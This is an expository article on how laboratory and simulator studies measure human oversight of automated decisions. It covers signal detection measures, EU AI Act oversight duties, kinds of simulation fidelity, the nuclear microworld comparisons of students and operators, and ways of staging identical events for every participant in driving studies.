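# Simulation Fidelity and Laboratory Task Design in Studies of Human Oversight of Automated Decisions

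## What a laboratory study of human oversight measures

In human oversight of automated decisions, a person, the overseer, monitors the outputs of an automated system and can accept, correct or stop them. Overseers include a driver who watches a car steer itself, a radiologist who reads a scan that software has already marked, and a credit officer who signs off a computed score. Researchers in psychology, human factors and computer science study how often overseers catch the system's mistakes and what helps them catch more. They do most of this work in simulators and with laboratory tasks, where they can plant mistakes, and they hope that the results hold in practice. Whether the results hold depends partly on what the studies measure.

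A plain case comes from Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025), in *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*. They gave experts in psychology and computer science 82 student answers that an AI system had already marked, together with a sample solution, and 20 minutes to check the marks. That is a little under 15 seconds per answer. The purpose was to learn what the experts wanted from an interface, but the task is about as simple as oversight gets. For each answer the system proposes a mark, which is either right or wrong, and the examiner either lets it stand or rejects it. So there are four possible outcomes:

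| | Overseer accepts | Overseer rejects |
|---|---|---|
| Output is right | Correct acceptance | False alarm (good advice overruled) |
| Output is wrong | Miss (error gets through) | Hit (error caught) |

The names come from signal detection theory, a framework from the psychology of perception that describes how people tell a signal from noise. *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems* (Langer, Baum and Schlicker, 2024) applies it to oversight, where the signal is an inaccurate or unfair output.

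Suppose the system has given 100 marks and 10 of them are wrong. An examiner who accepts every mark makes 90 correct decisions. A more careful examiner catches 8 of the 10 wrong marks but also overturns 8 of the 90 right ones, so she also makes 90 correct decisions (8 errors caught and 82 right marks left alone). Overall accuracy, the share of decisions that were correct, is 90% for both, although only the second examiner caught any errors. If only one of the 100 marks were wrong, the examiner who accepts every mark would score 99%.

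Two separate rates fix this. The hit rate is the share of wrong outputs the overseer rejects, and the false-alarm rate is the share of right outputs she rejects. The careful examiner has a hit rate of 80% and a false-alarm rate of about 9%, while her colleague has zero for both. Neither rate is much use alone, since an overseer who rejects everything has a perfect hit rate. False alarms also do harm. Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) point out in *Keeping an Eye on AI* that overseers can introduce errors and biases that the system did not have.

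### Sensitivity and criterion

A low hit rate can have two causes. The overseer may be unable to tell wrong outputs from right ones, or she may tell them apart fairly well but want a lot of evidence before she overrules a machine. It matters which of these a study has found, because better displays might help an overseer who can't tell the outputs apart, while a reluctant one probably needs different instructions or incentives.

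Signal detection theory separates them with a simple model. Each output leaves the overseer with some amount of evidence that something is wrong. Right outputs produce amounts that scatter around a low average, wrong outputs produce amounts that scatter around a higher one, and the two bell curves overlap. Sensitivity, written d′, is how well the person tells right from wrong outputs. *Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making* (2019) defines it as the distance between the two averages, in standard deviations. The criterion, written c, is how much suspicion the person needs before she intervenes. Researchers compute both from the hit rate H and the false-alarm rate F:

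d′ = Z(H) − Z(F)

c = −0.5 × [Z(H) + Z(F)]

Z converts a proportion into a position on the normal curve, so Z(0.5) is 0 and Z(0.84) is about 1. A d′ of zero means the overseer is guessing. A c of zero means she has no bias toward accepting or rejecting outputs. A positive c means she wants strong evidence before she rejects an output, and a negative c means she rejects outputs on weak evidence.

An overseer with a d′ of 1.5 and a neutral criterion catches 77% of the wrong outputs and overrules 23% of the right ones. If her ability stays the same but her criterion rises to 0.75, she catches 50% and overrules 7%. When 10 outputs in 100 are wrong, this change raises her overall accuracy from 77% to 89%, even though she lets more errors through. The best criterion depends on how common failures are and how much harm each kind of mistake does.

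In *Same Performance, Hidden Bias*, Benk and Miller (2026) report an online experiment in which AI recommendations shifted people's decision criterion, a change that measuring accuracy alone would have missed. The 290 UK-based participants judged whether a particular theme was present in sets of 16 words, in 10 training trials with feedback and 10 test trials without. One group worked alone. Three groups saw a recommendation from GPT-4, which was right 70% of the time: one saw only the recommendation, one also saw explanations and uncertainty cues, and one also had tools for exploring other interpretations. A fifth group could explore the evidence but got no recommendation. Neither overall accuracy nor sensitivity differed significantly between the groups, but the criterion did. It was 1.16 for people working alone, and it was lower by 0.19 with only a recommendation, by 0.34 with explanations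 and by 0.21 with the exploration tools. The fifth group's criterion differed from that of people working alone by 0.09, which could be due to chance.

In Benk and Miller's study, the signal was a theme in a word puzzle. Participants' readiness to say that the theme was there changed, but this is different from readiness to overrule the AI, which limits what the result shows about oversight. The same answers would give different hit rates if the researchers treated the AI's wrong recommendations as the signal. Similarly, *Weighing votes in human-machine collaboration for hazard recognition* (2022) counts a hit when a participant correctly labels a photograph as hazardous. Readers need to check what counted as a signal before comparing hit rates across studies.

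Studies also use different indices, so identical behaviour can produce different numbers in two studies. Many report the criterion as β, a ratio whose neutral value is 1 rather than 0. Under the usual assumptions, β equals e raised to the power c × d′. *Towards a Signal Detection Based Measure for Assessing Information Quality* (2025) uses two other measures that do not assume normal curves.

Small counts can distort d′. Laboratory sessions often contain only a handful of wrong outputs, and with 10 of them each catch moves the hit rate by ten percentage points. An overseer who catches none or all of them has a hit rate of 0 or 1, for which Z is infinite. *Weighing votes in human-machine collaboration for hazard recognition* uses a common correction, replacing 0 with 0.5/n and 1 with (n − 0.5)/n, where n is the number of trials. Applying this correction to the examiner who waved through all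 100 marks, with n = 10 for the wrong marks and n = 90 for the right ones, gives her a hit rate of 5%, a false-alarm rate of 0.6% and a d′ of about 0.9. She never looked at an answer, so this apparent sensitivity comes entirely from the unequal counts. This is a good reason to look at the raw rates as well as d′.

Even a well-computed hit rate measures only part of the overseer's job. Gaube and colleagues separate monitoring, in which the overseer gathers evidence until it warrants action, from intervention, which also takes authority, skill, time and willingness. In most laboratory tasks, intervention is a key press that carries no penalty and that no manager asks about afterwards. An overseer can also reject a wrong output without correcting it, as when an examiner replaces one wrong mark with another. In some settings, such as driving, the overseer's task is to take over when the automation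 reaches its limit. Researchers then measure how quickly and safely the overseer regains control, and the four-way table captures rather little of that.

### Why researchers stage failures

Studying oversight by observing people at work can require a very large number of observations. If a system gives one wrong output in 1,000, an observer has to watch about 100,000 outputs to see 100 failures, and those failures will differ in difficulty, timing and consequence. By contrast, participants in Benk and Miller's study got bad advice in roughly three out of ten trials.

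Some failures are also too dangerous to wait for, let alone provoke. In *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees data protection in EU institutions, describes a fatal 2016 crash in which a Tesla on autopilot failed to detect a white truck against a bright sky. It also cites the two Boeing 737 MAX crashes of 2018 and 2019, in which pilots struggled to override an automatic system that pushed the nose down. Investigators can learn a great deal from such accidents, but they cannot calculate a hit rate from them, because they rarely hear about the occasions when a driver or crew noticed the problem in time.

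The opposite gap is at least as serious in office work, where misses often go unrecorded. If a credit model rejects an applicant who would have repaid, and the officer signs, there is no loan and no repayment record, so nobody learns that the output was wrong. The hit rate is the share of all wrong outputs that overseers catch, but in practice people often know only about the ones that somebody caught. A hit rate computed from those alone would be close to 100% however well or badly the overseers performed.

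In a laboratory study, the researcher knows the right answer to every case because she chose the cases. The EDPS describes a 2023 experiment in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms, each with a category suggested by AI. Their accuracy fell significantly when the suggestion was wrong. To measure that drop from routine hospital records, researchers would first have had to establish each patient's correct diagnosis.

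### From written cases to field trials

"Laboratory" covers a wide range of settings. Written cases are at one end of the range. Participants read about a situation and a recommendation, then state what they would do. These studies cost little to run, hundreds of people can take part online, and everyone gets exactly the same material. However, the situation does not change as participants respond, and their answers have no consequences. Puzzle experiments such as Benk and Miller's add real decisions with right answers, but they use a proxy task, a simpler task that stands in for the decision being studied. Benk and Miller used word puzzles to stand in for forensic work.

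A microworld is a simplified computer simulation of a changing system that a participant can learn in hours. The participant has to divide her attention as the system changes, and her actions affect what she faces later. Two people who act differently in the second minute are in different situations by the tenth, so the researcher cannot fully control what each of them sees.

Part-task simulators reproduce one piece of a real job with realistic equipment, such as an image-reading workstation without the ward around it. They allow researchers to study professionals, who have knowledge and habits that students lack. However, professionals are scarce and expensive, so samples are smaller, and differences in experience between participants can hide the effect under study. A full simulator reproduces the whole job, using a vehicle cab with a projected road and perhaps motion, or a mock ward with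 colleagues and interruptions. Researchers can then see how oversight competes with the person's other tasks. But each session costs a lot and yields few staged failures, more things vary at once, and some participants drop out because the simulator makes them sick.

On a test track, the vehicle, its physics and some of the risk are real. But weather and light change between runs, and the researcher can stage only failures that will not hurt anyone. A field trial is the most realistic setting, because people use the system in their actual work, with their own deadlines and motivations, for months if necessary. The researcher may be able to randomly assign who gets the system, but she usually cannot control when it fails and may never learn that it has failed.

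How closely an experiment resembles real work depends on its fidelity, meaning which features of the real task the setting reproduces. The range of settings is therefore not a strict ranking. A credit officer who reads a written loan file in an experiment is doing something close to her daily work, while a student in an expensive truck simulator may be doing something very unlike a truck driver's job.

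### Internal and external validity

Researchers describe what they gain and lose along this range in terms of internal and external validity. A study has internal validity to the extent that the manipulation, and nothing else, caused the result. It has external validity to the extent that the result holds for other people, tasks, systems and places.

Benk and Miller assigned participants to groups at random and kept the puzzles and the AI's outputs the same for everyone, so the differences in criterion very likely came from the interface. But the group with the largest shift saw explanations and uncertainty cues together, so the experiment cannot show which of the two was responsible. It is less clear whether the result holds outside the laboratory. Benk and Miller open with forensic analysts who search thousands of files for a suspect, whereas their evidence comes from lay people solving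 word puzzles for about 35 minutes. They acknowledge that they chose a static task to prioritize internal validity, and they name expert populations and more interactive use as open questions. Participants with more task knowledge had higher sensitivity but the same criterion, which suggests that experts might shift too, although knowledge of word puzzles is quite different from ten years of forensic experience.

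I don't think internal and external validity are a straight trade, because a realistic study that isn't rigorous may not be relevant either. If a field trial cannot separate the effect of a new display from the effect of the training that came with it, it has no clear finding to apply anywhere, however real the setting.

### Why the law makes this a practical question

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act, as currently worded on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, requires that people be able to oversee high-risk systems "effectively" while they are in use. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, stay aware of their own tendency to over-rely on it (automation bias), disregard or reverse an output, and stop the system.

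These duties do not apply yet. The European Parliament and Council postponed them in July 2026 through *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), partly because the technical standards were late. They will apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in Annex III of the Act and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that fall under the product-safety laws in Annex I. The European Commission's *AI Act* overview gives credit scoring and exam scoring as examples of high-risk uses, and robot-assisted surgery as an example of a product. Systems on the market before the relevant date come under the rules only if their design changes significantly afterwards, but providers and deployers of high-risk systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless. The European standard on human oversight is still a draft, and DIN (2026), the German standards institute, gives 7 October 2026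 as the end of its public enquiry.

Article 14 sets no minimum hit rate and prescribes no test. Langer, Lazar and Baum (2025), in *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?*, expect compliance testing to fall somewhere between checklists and experiments. An auditor with a checklist can confirm that a stop button exists and that the overseer has been trained. Testing whether the overseer would press the button at the right moment requires an experiment in which overseers monitor a system for a set time and researchers record which bad outputs the overseers detect and override. Langer and colleagues warn that such experiments are expensive and that their results may not transfer from one context to another.

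The choice of measure would matter a good deal in such a test. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, argue that because Article 14 singles out over-reliance, it may push providers to design systems whose overseers correct too much. Over-reliance causes the misses in the four-way table, and the law does not mention false alarms. A provider could raise the hit rate by making overseers more suspicious, without improving their ability to tell good outputs from bad. If a test reported only the hit rate, this would look like an improvement.

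## What fidelity means and which parts of a task it covers

Anyone testing whether an overseer would press the stop button has to decide how much of the real job to simulate. A simulator can match the job well in one respect and badly in another, though people often speak of its fidelity as a single overall level, high or low.

Physical fidelity is how closely a simulation's equipment, sights, sounds and motion match the real ones. Functional fidelity is how closely the simulated system's responses to a person's actions match those of the real system. Psychological fidelity is how closely the attention, knowledge and motives that the simulated task draws on match those of the real task.

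A simulation of a nuclear control room can have one kind of fidelity without another. A mock-up with the right panels, lights and alarm sounds, but nothing working behind them, has high physical fidelity and no functional fidelity. A laptop program in which opening a valve cools the simulated reactor at about the right speed has good functional fidelity but looks nothing like the plant. Either simulation has low psychological fidelity if the participant is a student who can't tell an odd reading from a normal one, or who knows that mistakes have no consequences.

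### From training research to oversight

The idea of fidelity comes from research on training. Edward Thorndike and Robert Woodworth argued in 1901 that practice on one task improves another only to the extent that the two share elements. This seems to imply that a flight simulator should copy as much of the cockpit as the budget allows, but it does not identify which elements matter. Robert Hays and Michael Singer (1989), in *Simulation Fidelity in Training System Design*, separated a training device's physical characteristics from its functional ones.

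Hamstra, Brydges and colleagues (2014), in *Reconsidering Fidelity in Simulation-Based Training*, proposed that medical educators abandon the word "fidelity". Educators mostly used it for how much a mannequin looked and felt like a patient, and several studies had found that this resemblance had little to do with how much students learned. In its place, they suggested the narrower terms "physical resemblance" and "functional task alignment", and they wanted educators to shift their emphasis from the first to the second. Functional task alignment means that what the learner has to do with the simulator corresponds to what she would have to do with a patient.

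The complaint also applies to oversight research, where "high-fidelity simulator" often refers mainly to the hardware. Dropping the word "fidelity" seems unnecessary if researchers say which kind they mean. They also need psychological fidelity, because whether a person overrules a machine depends on what she knows, what she expects and what she has to lose. How much of each kind to build depends on the research question. *Appropriately Representing Military Tasks for Human-Machine Teaming Research* (Tossell, Kim and colleagues, 2020) describes how the US Air Force Academy chooses among laboratory robots, flight simulators and real cars according to the aim of the study.

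### Realism, ecological validity and representative design

Realism here means how real a simulation feels to the participant. Researchers measure it with questionnaires, often under the name "presence". It can vary independently of fidelity. People become absorbed in video games with absurd physics, and a loan officer can work on a perfect copy of her own software while still feeling that she is in an experiment.

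Ecological validity has two meanings. Most researchers now use it for whether a result holds in everyday settings, which is close to external validity. Egon Brunswik, the psychologist who introduced the term in the 1940s, used it for the correlation between a cue and the thing a person is trying to judge. Suppose a credit system displays a confidence figure, and in practice low figures tend to go with wrong scores. If an experimenter assigns the figures at random, the cue has no ecological validity in the laboratory, and a participant who learns to ignore it is behaving sensibly there. Her hit rate would be a poor guide to what she does at work, where low figures help her spot wrong scores.

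Brunswik wanted psychologists to sample situations as carefully as they sample people, and he called this representative design. In his 1944 study of size perception, an experimenter stopped one student at irregular moments in her daily life and asked her to estimate the size of whatever she was looking at. Her estimates therefore covered the mix of objects, distances and lighting she normally encountered, which a set of stimuli on a laboratory table would not have reproduced.

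In a fully representative sample of an automated system's outputs, errors would be as rare as they are in practice, so researchers who stage failures give up some representativeness on purpose. They can limit the loss by taking the staged failures from real ones, with their usual difficulty and surrounding cues, instead of inventing errors that are easy to score.

### A loan screen and a car cab

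Because so much of a loan officer's job takes place on a screen, a researcher can achieve nearly complete physical fidelity for the price of a computer by copying the software and loading real application files. Functional fidelity is also high if the copy lets the officer do what she does at work, such as opening the payslips or correcting an income figure and watching the score change. If it offers only "approve" and "reject", functional fidelity drops even though the screen looks the same.

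The remaining gap between the experiment and the real job is psychological. A real loan officer brings the right knowledge, but in the experiment no applicant complains and no loan defaults, so the officer lacks the motives those consequences create. Better hardware can't supply those motives, but paying participants for correct decisions might supply some of them.

Suppose a driver sits in a real car cab on a moving platform, with a road projected all around her and an automated driving system that fails every two minutes, or about 20 times in a 40-minute session. Physical and functional fidelity are both high, because the cab looks right and the car responds properly when she turns the wheel. But the frequent failures give her good reason to keep watching the road. The study measures people who expect a failure at any moment, whereas the drivers it is meant to describe have let the car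 steer itself for months without trouble.

Psychological fidelity is low here because the failures come too often, even though each one may be an excellent copy of a real failure. This is a problem of representative design. Without changing the simulator, the researcher could fix much of it by staging one failure late in a long drive, although she would then get only one observation per driver.

### The case for microworlds and for full-scope simulators

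The most direct evidence on how much is lost in a simple setting comes from nuclear power. A full-scope simulator is a working replica of a plant's main control room. According to *Novices as models of expert operators*, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission began requiring plants to have simulation facilities for testing and retraining operators after the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island. These simulators therefore exist, but researchers have to compete for them and for the people who can run them.

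The argument for microworlds starts from the shortage of licensed operators. According to *Studying Control Room Operations on a Shoestring Budget*, operators are expensive and their employers need them full time, so even organisations that own a full-scope simulator struggle to get large enough samples. Rancor is a microworld that simulates a simplified reactor on a laptop. Lew, Ulrich and colleagues (2017) report in *Applications of the rancor microworld nuclear power plant simulator* that people with no expertise can learn to run it competently within an hour.

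Simpler simulators also give researchers more control. Park, Boring and colleagues (2022), in *A framework to collect human reliability analysis data for nuclear power plants*, point out that small changes, such as a different font size or colour code, are hard to test in a full-scope simulator because its interface is difficult to reprogram. The complexity of a real control room also makes it hard to tell why a particular error happened.

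A microworld can provide a fairly clean test of human oversight with little equipment. Ramos, Ramos and colleagues (2023) propose one in *Experimental Set-Up for Evaluating Operator Performance through Operations Control Room Simulation*. The participant watches an automated refinery boiler and opens a valve if the water level gets too high or too low. The automation works properly at first, to build her confidence. Later the level passes its limit and the alarm stays silent, although the level display is still correct. The researchers would record how long she takes to react and whether she does the right thing. The design has no results so far.

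The argument for full-scope simulators is that they include what a simple laboratory task leaves out. Control-room crews follow long written procedures, take direction from a supervisor, and check each other's actions. Experienced operators also know what a plant normally does before a pump fails, which can't be learned in an hour. Researchers dispute whether laboratory findings about degrees of automation hold for expert crews in control rooms.

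### Students and operators on the same microworld

Idaho National Laboratory (INL), a US government laboratory, and Chosun University in South Korea have tried to measure the difference. They wanted data for human reliability analysis, which estimates how likely operators are to make particular errors. Much of that field still relies on data from the 1960s to the early 1980s, mostly from outside the nuclear industry. These studies define an error as a departure from the written procedure, such as skipping a step or adjusting a valve too far. The studies therefore test whether students and simple simulators can stand in for real operators and control rooms, not how often people catch a machine's mistakes.

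In *Human Unimodel for Nuclear Technology to Enhance Reliability (HUNTER) Demonstration*, Park, Boring and colleagues (2022) compared 20 operators from Korean plants with 20 nuclear engineering students, all using Rancor. After two or three hours of training, each participant ran six scenarios, three of normal operation and three in which something failed. The table gives the averages. The p-value is the probability of a difference at least this large if the two groups did not really differ.

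| Measure | Students | Operators | p |
|---|---|---|---|
| Workload rating (higher is heavier) | 4.15 | 3.12 | 0.001 |
| Self-rated situation awareness (higher is better) | 18.2 | 20.2 | 0.027 |
| Errors per 100 tasks | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.046 |
| Seconds per task | 5.1 | 4.8 | 0.148 |
| Eye fixations per task | 4.6 | 4.5 | 0.706 |
| Control actions per task | 0.362 | 0.355 | 0.727 |

Situation awareness means knowing what is going on and what is likely to happen next. Students felt busier and less aware and made about one and a half times as many errors, while the last three measures did not differ significantly.

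Some of that agreement arises only because the averages combine normal operation with failures. In normal operation the operators were slower than the students, at 6.2 seconds per task against 5.6. Together with the overall averages, these figures imply that when something failed the operators took about 3.4 seconds and the students about 4.7. Both groups sped up, but the students' change was less than a third of the operators'. A researcher with only student data would have found the right direction but badly underestimated the size, which is a failure of relative validity. Eye fixations followed the same pattern. Control actions come closest to real agreement, although the test for a similar pattern in them only just missed significance (p = 0.053).

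Errors were also more strongly correlated with reported workload among students (0.49) than among operators (0.17, which could be due to chance). A display that lightens the workload might therefore reduce students' errors but have little effect on operators' errors.

### The microworld against full-scope data

Park and colleagues compared the errors in this experiment with those of licensed crews in a Korean database of full-scope simulator data. The crews made 189 errors in 31,962 opportunities (0.59%). On Rancor, the operators made 54 in 8,368 (0.65%) and the students made 78 in 8,307 (0.94%). The crews' and operators' error rates were close, but the kinds of error differed. Omissions, where somebody left out a step, made up 69% of the errors in the full-scope data. On Rancor they made up 30% of the operators' errors and 5% of the students', and the rest were wrong actions.

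A simple system has fewer steps to forget, which probably explains the lack of omissions. Most of the wrong actions were rule violations, such as going on to the next step before the reactor had reached the required 20%.

Error rates for the same type of task differed by a factor of up to about sixty between the full-scope simulator and Rancor. The gap was widest in dynamic control, such as cooling the reactor by continually adjusting valves. The rate of wrong actions was 0.85% on the full-scope simulator, while on Rancor operators went wrong in 15 of 43 attempts (35%) and students in 22 of 44 (50%). The Rancor rates lack absolute validity because they can't be used to estimate how often such errors happen in a plant.

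It is unclear how much of the gap comes from the simulator, because the people, team size, procedures and scenarios also differed between the database and the Rancor experiment. The database draws on ordinary training sessions, according to *Simulator Data Analysis to Inform Digitalized Environment Impacts on Human Reliability* (Park, Boring and Ulrich, 2024). It includes 165 training records from digital control rooms between 2017 and 2019, in which operators used the simulators of their home plants. A matched experiment would put the same operators through equivalent scenarios on both types of simulator.

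Rancor can produce data on only 12 of the 22 task types in the full-scope database, a gap that error rates cannot show. It has a single participant, so nobody gives or receives instructions. Park and colleagues also list diagnosing a fault, predicting what the plant will do and checking a reading for abnormality as tasks on which it cannot provide data. This is probably the most serious limitation for research on oversight, because deciding whether something looks abnormal is a large part of an overseer's job.

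### Expertise, complexity and practice

A more complex simulator can affect novices and experts differently. Yang, Park and colleagues (2023), in *Comparison of Error Rate Depending on Operator Expertise and Simulator Complexity*, tested 36 operators and 36 students on two simulators, Rancor and the Compact Nuclear Simulator. The latter has a more complicated plant model and interface than Rancor but is still much simpler than a control room. The students' error rate rose from 0.95% on Rancor to 1.68% on the Compact Nuclear Simulator, while the operators' rate was 0.59% on Rancor and 0.51% on the Compact Nuclear Simulator, a difference well within chance. The students' error rate was therefore 1.6 times the operators' on Rancor and 3.3 times on the more complex simulator. These results suggest that a very simple task can hide most of the effect of expertise, and that a study with students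 alone would have overstated how much the choice of simulator affects professionals.

Practice narrows the gap between students and operators on some measures. In *An Experimental Investigation of Students' Learning Effects* (Yang, Park and colleagues, 2023), 16 students used Rancor four times, about two weeks apart. Their error rate fell from 2.4% to 0.7%, close to the 0.6% of the operators in the earlier study. Their time per task fell from 9.2 to 6.5 seconds, still slower than the operators' 4.8. The comparison somewhat favors the students, because the operators had only one session after two hours of training.

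Self-ratings did not help. These students rated their situation awareness at 29 in the first session and 34 in the last, far above the operators' 20, whereas the students in the 20-against-20 experiment had rated theirs below the operators'. Yang and colleagues suspect overconfidence. The two student groups also had different error rates in their first session on the same simulator, 2.4% and 0.9%. Skill evidently varies between groups of students, and a researcher with only one student sample can't know how skilled it is relative to others.

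### When more physical fidelity does not help

Massoth, Röder and colleagues (2019) directly tested whether a more lifelike simulator gives better results in medical training. *High-fidelity is not superior to low-fidelity simulation but leads to overconfidence* randomly assigned 135 fourth-year medical students to one of two versions of a resuscitation course with the same teaching content. One group trained in a simulated intensive care unit on a mannequin with a voice, palpable pulses, reacting pupils and skin that could turn blue. The other used a standard resuscitation mannequin in an ordinary ward room.

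Both groups gained about 4.5 points on a 20-question knowledge test. Teams of four were then filmed handling a simulated cardiac arrest. The groups performed similarly on most of the roughly 25 items that raters scored, but the group with the plainer mannequin did significantly better on four. For example, 42% kept up chest compressions while the defibrillator charged, against 21% in the other group. This advantage is weak evidence, because a few of so many items can differ by chance, and the raters and tutors knew which group they were watching. The lack of any clear benefit from the expensive mannequin is harder to dismiss, though Massoth and colleagues cite an earlier study in which expert assessors scored the high-fidelity group higher on practical performance.

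The two groups of students differed much more in their opinions than in their performance. After the course, 41% of the high-fidelity group thought they were better at resuscitation than the other group, although they had never seen that group perform it. Of the whole high-fidelity group, 88% still considered high-fidelity simulation the better way to learn, compared with 38% of the plain-mannequin group.

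This experiment was about training, not measuring oversight. A trainer wants people to perform better later, whereas a researcher measuring oversight wants them to behave as they would at work. A lifelike mannequin might help with the second aim even if it does nothing for the first. Still, if impressive equipment can convince people that they have learned more when they have not, then an overseer's remark that a simulator felt real is poor evidence that she behaved in it as she normally does.

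*Team performance training for medical students* also found that students reported more stress and a stronger sense of presence in high-fidelity sessions but worked better as teams in low-fidelity ones. The high-fidelity sessions simulated several injuries at once, while the low-fidelity sessions simulated a single emergency case, so harder cases could explain the lower teamwork scores.

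## Giving every participant the same task

Suppose a researcher programs a lorry to pull out of a side road eight minutes into a simulated drive. By then a driver who keeps to 110 km/h is about 2.7 km farther along than one who keeps to 90 km/h, so the lorry can pull out in front of at most one of them. Microworlds have the same problem, and good functional fidelity makes it worse, because small differences in behaviour then have the consequences they would have in reality. If one overseer catches a failure and another misses one, the reason may be that they faced different failures.

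The simplest remedy is to split the session into short scenarios and return everyone to the same starting point each time. Faas, Uth and colleagues (2026), in *Don't blame me*, had 274 people oversee a delivery drone through ten 40-second videos. Thirty seconds into each video, an alarm signalled a critical situation, such as bad weather. When the video stopped, six possible actions appeared, and the participant had seven seconds to choose one or reject them all. A bad choice crashed the drone but did not change the next video, so everyone faced the same ten situations. The drawback is that decisions have no later effects, whereas a real drone that takes a detour has less battery left afterwards.

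Longer simulations need a way to recover when something goes wrong. Papelis, Ahmad and Watson, in *Developing Scenarios to Determine Effects of Driver Performance*, give the example of a driver who misses a turn because she is on the phone. Without a route back, the rest of her session is lost. They recommend preparing restart scenarios, which begin partway along the original route and contain only the remaining events.

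### Events that wait for the participant

In a continuous drive, researchers usually stage events with triggers. Papelis and colleagues describe a trigger as a condition paired with an action. The software keeps checking the condition and carries out the action as soon as the condition is true. For example, when the driver is 30 seconds from an intersection, a car in the next lane cuts in front of her.

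Allen, Rosenthal and colleagues (2003), in *Scenarios Produced by Procedural Methods for Driving Research, Assessment and Training Applications*, give the basic formula:

D = U × T

D is how far away the hazard should be when it appears, U is the driver's speed, and T is the time she should have before reaching it. In *How Traffic Situations and Non-Driving Related Tasks Affect the Take-Over Quality*, Radlmayr, Gold and colleagues used a crash scene that suddenly appeared 233 m ahead of an automated car. At 120 km/h, or 33.3 metres per second, that is 7.0 seconds away. A fixed distance works well when the automation holds the speed constant, but not when drivers choose their own speed. The table compares a hazard that always appears at 233 m with one that always appears 7 seconds ahead. The braking columns give the steady deceleration, in m/s², that would stop the car just short of the hazard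 if the driver began braking after 2.5 seconds.

| Speed | Time to a hazard at 233 m | Braking needed | Distance that gives 7 s | Braking needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 km/h | 8.4 s | 2.4 | 194 m | 3.1 |
| 120 km/h | 7.0 s | 3.7 | 233 m | 3.7 |
| 140 km/h | 6.0 s | 5.6 | 272 m | 4.3 |

With the fixed distance, the slowest driver gets 2.4 seconds more than the fastest, so differences in their reactions would partly reflect how fast they like to drive. The alternative is to trigger the hazard at a fixed time to collision (the time until the car would hit it at its current speed), which gives everyone the same 7 seconds. Faster drivers still have to brake harder to stop, but by a factor of 1.4 instead of 2.4.

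This matters for one of Radlmayr and colleagues' comparisons, in which 16 people drove manually through the same situations to show how drivers who had been in control all along would cope. If the distance stayed at 233 m, anyone in that group driving at 110 km/h had 7.6 seconds.

The same arithmetic applies outside the laboratory. *Portobello* (2024) describes a system for adding simulated events to a drive in a real car. Researchers place virtual triggers on a full-scale map of the route, and the distance between trigger and event limits the driver's time to respond.

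Drivers do not always meet the conditions that trigger an event. Papelis and colleagues discuss an event in which the car ahead must brake while the participant is one second behind it. Many people will not follow that closely, and if the car ahead slows down to close the gap, they slow down too. Having another car overtake and cut in shortens the gap before the driver can restore her usual distance. Researchers may also want everyone to respond in the same way, such as by braking, so that they can compare how hard people brake. Putting a car in the left lane stops drivers from swerving that way, although some may still steer onto the shoulder.

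### Matching a test track in Iowa

Brown, Marshall and colleagues, in *Replicating Test Track Protocols in a Simulator*, tested how closely a simulator could reproduce events from a real track. Two earlier collision-warning studies from one research programme had disagreed. In the simulator study, sound warnings helped drivers react sooner, while on the test track only a seat-belt tensioner helped. Brown and colleagues thought differences in platform and procedure might be responsible, so they copied the track procedure on the University of Iowa's large motion-based simulator.

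Participants followed a car at 35 mph, keeping about 110 feet behind it. From time to time they also read and recalled numbers from a screen at 90 degrees to their line of sight. They earned money for both tasks and believed the study was about keeping a steady distance. On the fourth straight, while the participant was looking at the numbers, the car ahead changed lanes and revealed a stopped car. The table shows the average time to collision, in seconds, with the stopped car at three points.

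| Point in the event | Planned | Test track | Simulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction to start the number task | 5.5 | 5.41 | 5.52 |
| Numbers appear | 3.4 | 3.12 | 3.33 |
| Collision warning | 2.1 | 2.06 | 2.12 |

The simulator's average timing was closer to the plan than the track's at all three points, but its timing was no more consistent between drivers. At the first point, it varied more (a standard deviation of 0.25 seconds, compared with 0.17 on the track).

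Drivers on the track looked back at the road when they were on average 1.03 seconds from a collision. In the simulator, the average was 0.44 seconds according to an eye tracker and 1.16 seconds according to people who coded the video. This comparison is harder to interpret because the measuring method made a much bigger difference than any error in staging the event.

To get this precision, Brown and colleagues also dropped 20 of the 56 people who enrolled, mostly for being too far from the car ahead or not looking away when the event began. This probably removed some of the most careful drivers, since those who remained had followed closely and looked away on cue. That left 36 participants for six combinations of course and warning, or about six per combination. Brown and colleagues found no significant difference between a simulated test track and a simulated road, but with groups this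 small they could easily have missed one.

### Actors, written advice and hidden operators

If a scenario includes another person, that person has to behave the same way with every participant. Researchers write a script that covers what the person says and when, and what they do if the participant asks an unexpected question or does nothing.

Researchers can also prepare the automated system's advice in advance, as in a simulated intensive-care unit with a scripted nurse and synthetic AI recommendations. In *Following Delegation Traces to Study Human Oversight in Interaction with Multimodal AI*, Chiatti, Matteucci and Schiaffonati (2026) asked 56 people, mostly computer science and engineering students, to judge answers about the same seven videos of everyday activities. They generated the answers with an AI model before the study so that everyone in the same condition saw the same ones.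 Some groups saw only correct answers taken from the benchmark and were told that these came from an AI. In a later cohort, other groups saw deliberate errors. Preparing advice in advance gives researchers nearly complete control over the system's mistakes, but the system can't respond to unanticipated questions.

In the Wizard of Oz method, a hidden experimenter produces what the participant takes to be the machine's behaviour. She might type a chatbot's replies or steer a car that appears to drive itself. This lets researchers study systems that do not exist yet and handle requests that no script covers. But the experimenter introduces variation, because she may respond more slowly when tired or help participants more in the condition she expects to do well. Researchers can reduce this risk by giving her written rules for her responses and keeping her unaware of each participant's condition.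 They can also record her response times and check whether these differed between conditions.

### Training everyone to the same standard

Two participants who face the same events still have different tasks if one is struggling with the brake pedal. Hock, Kraus and colleagues (2018), in *How to Design Valid Simulator Studies for Investigating User Experience*, found no standard procedure for simulator training. Sessions in the studies they reviewed lasted from two minutes to two days. One study they cite found that the benefit of training levels off after about five minutes, or eight for drivers over 65, while others report that people need 10 to 30 minutes to feel used to the simulator.

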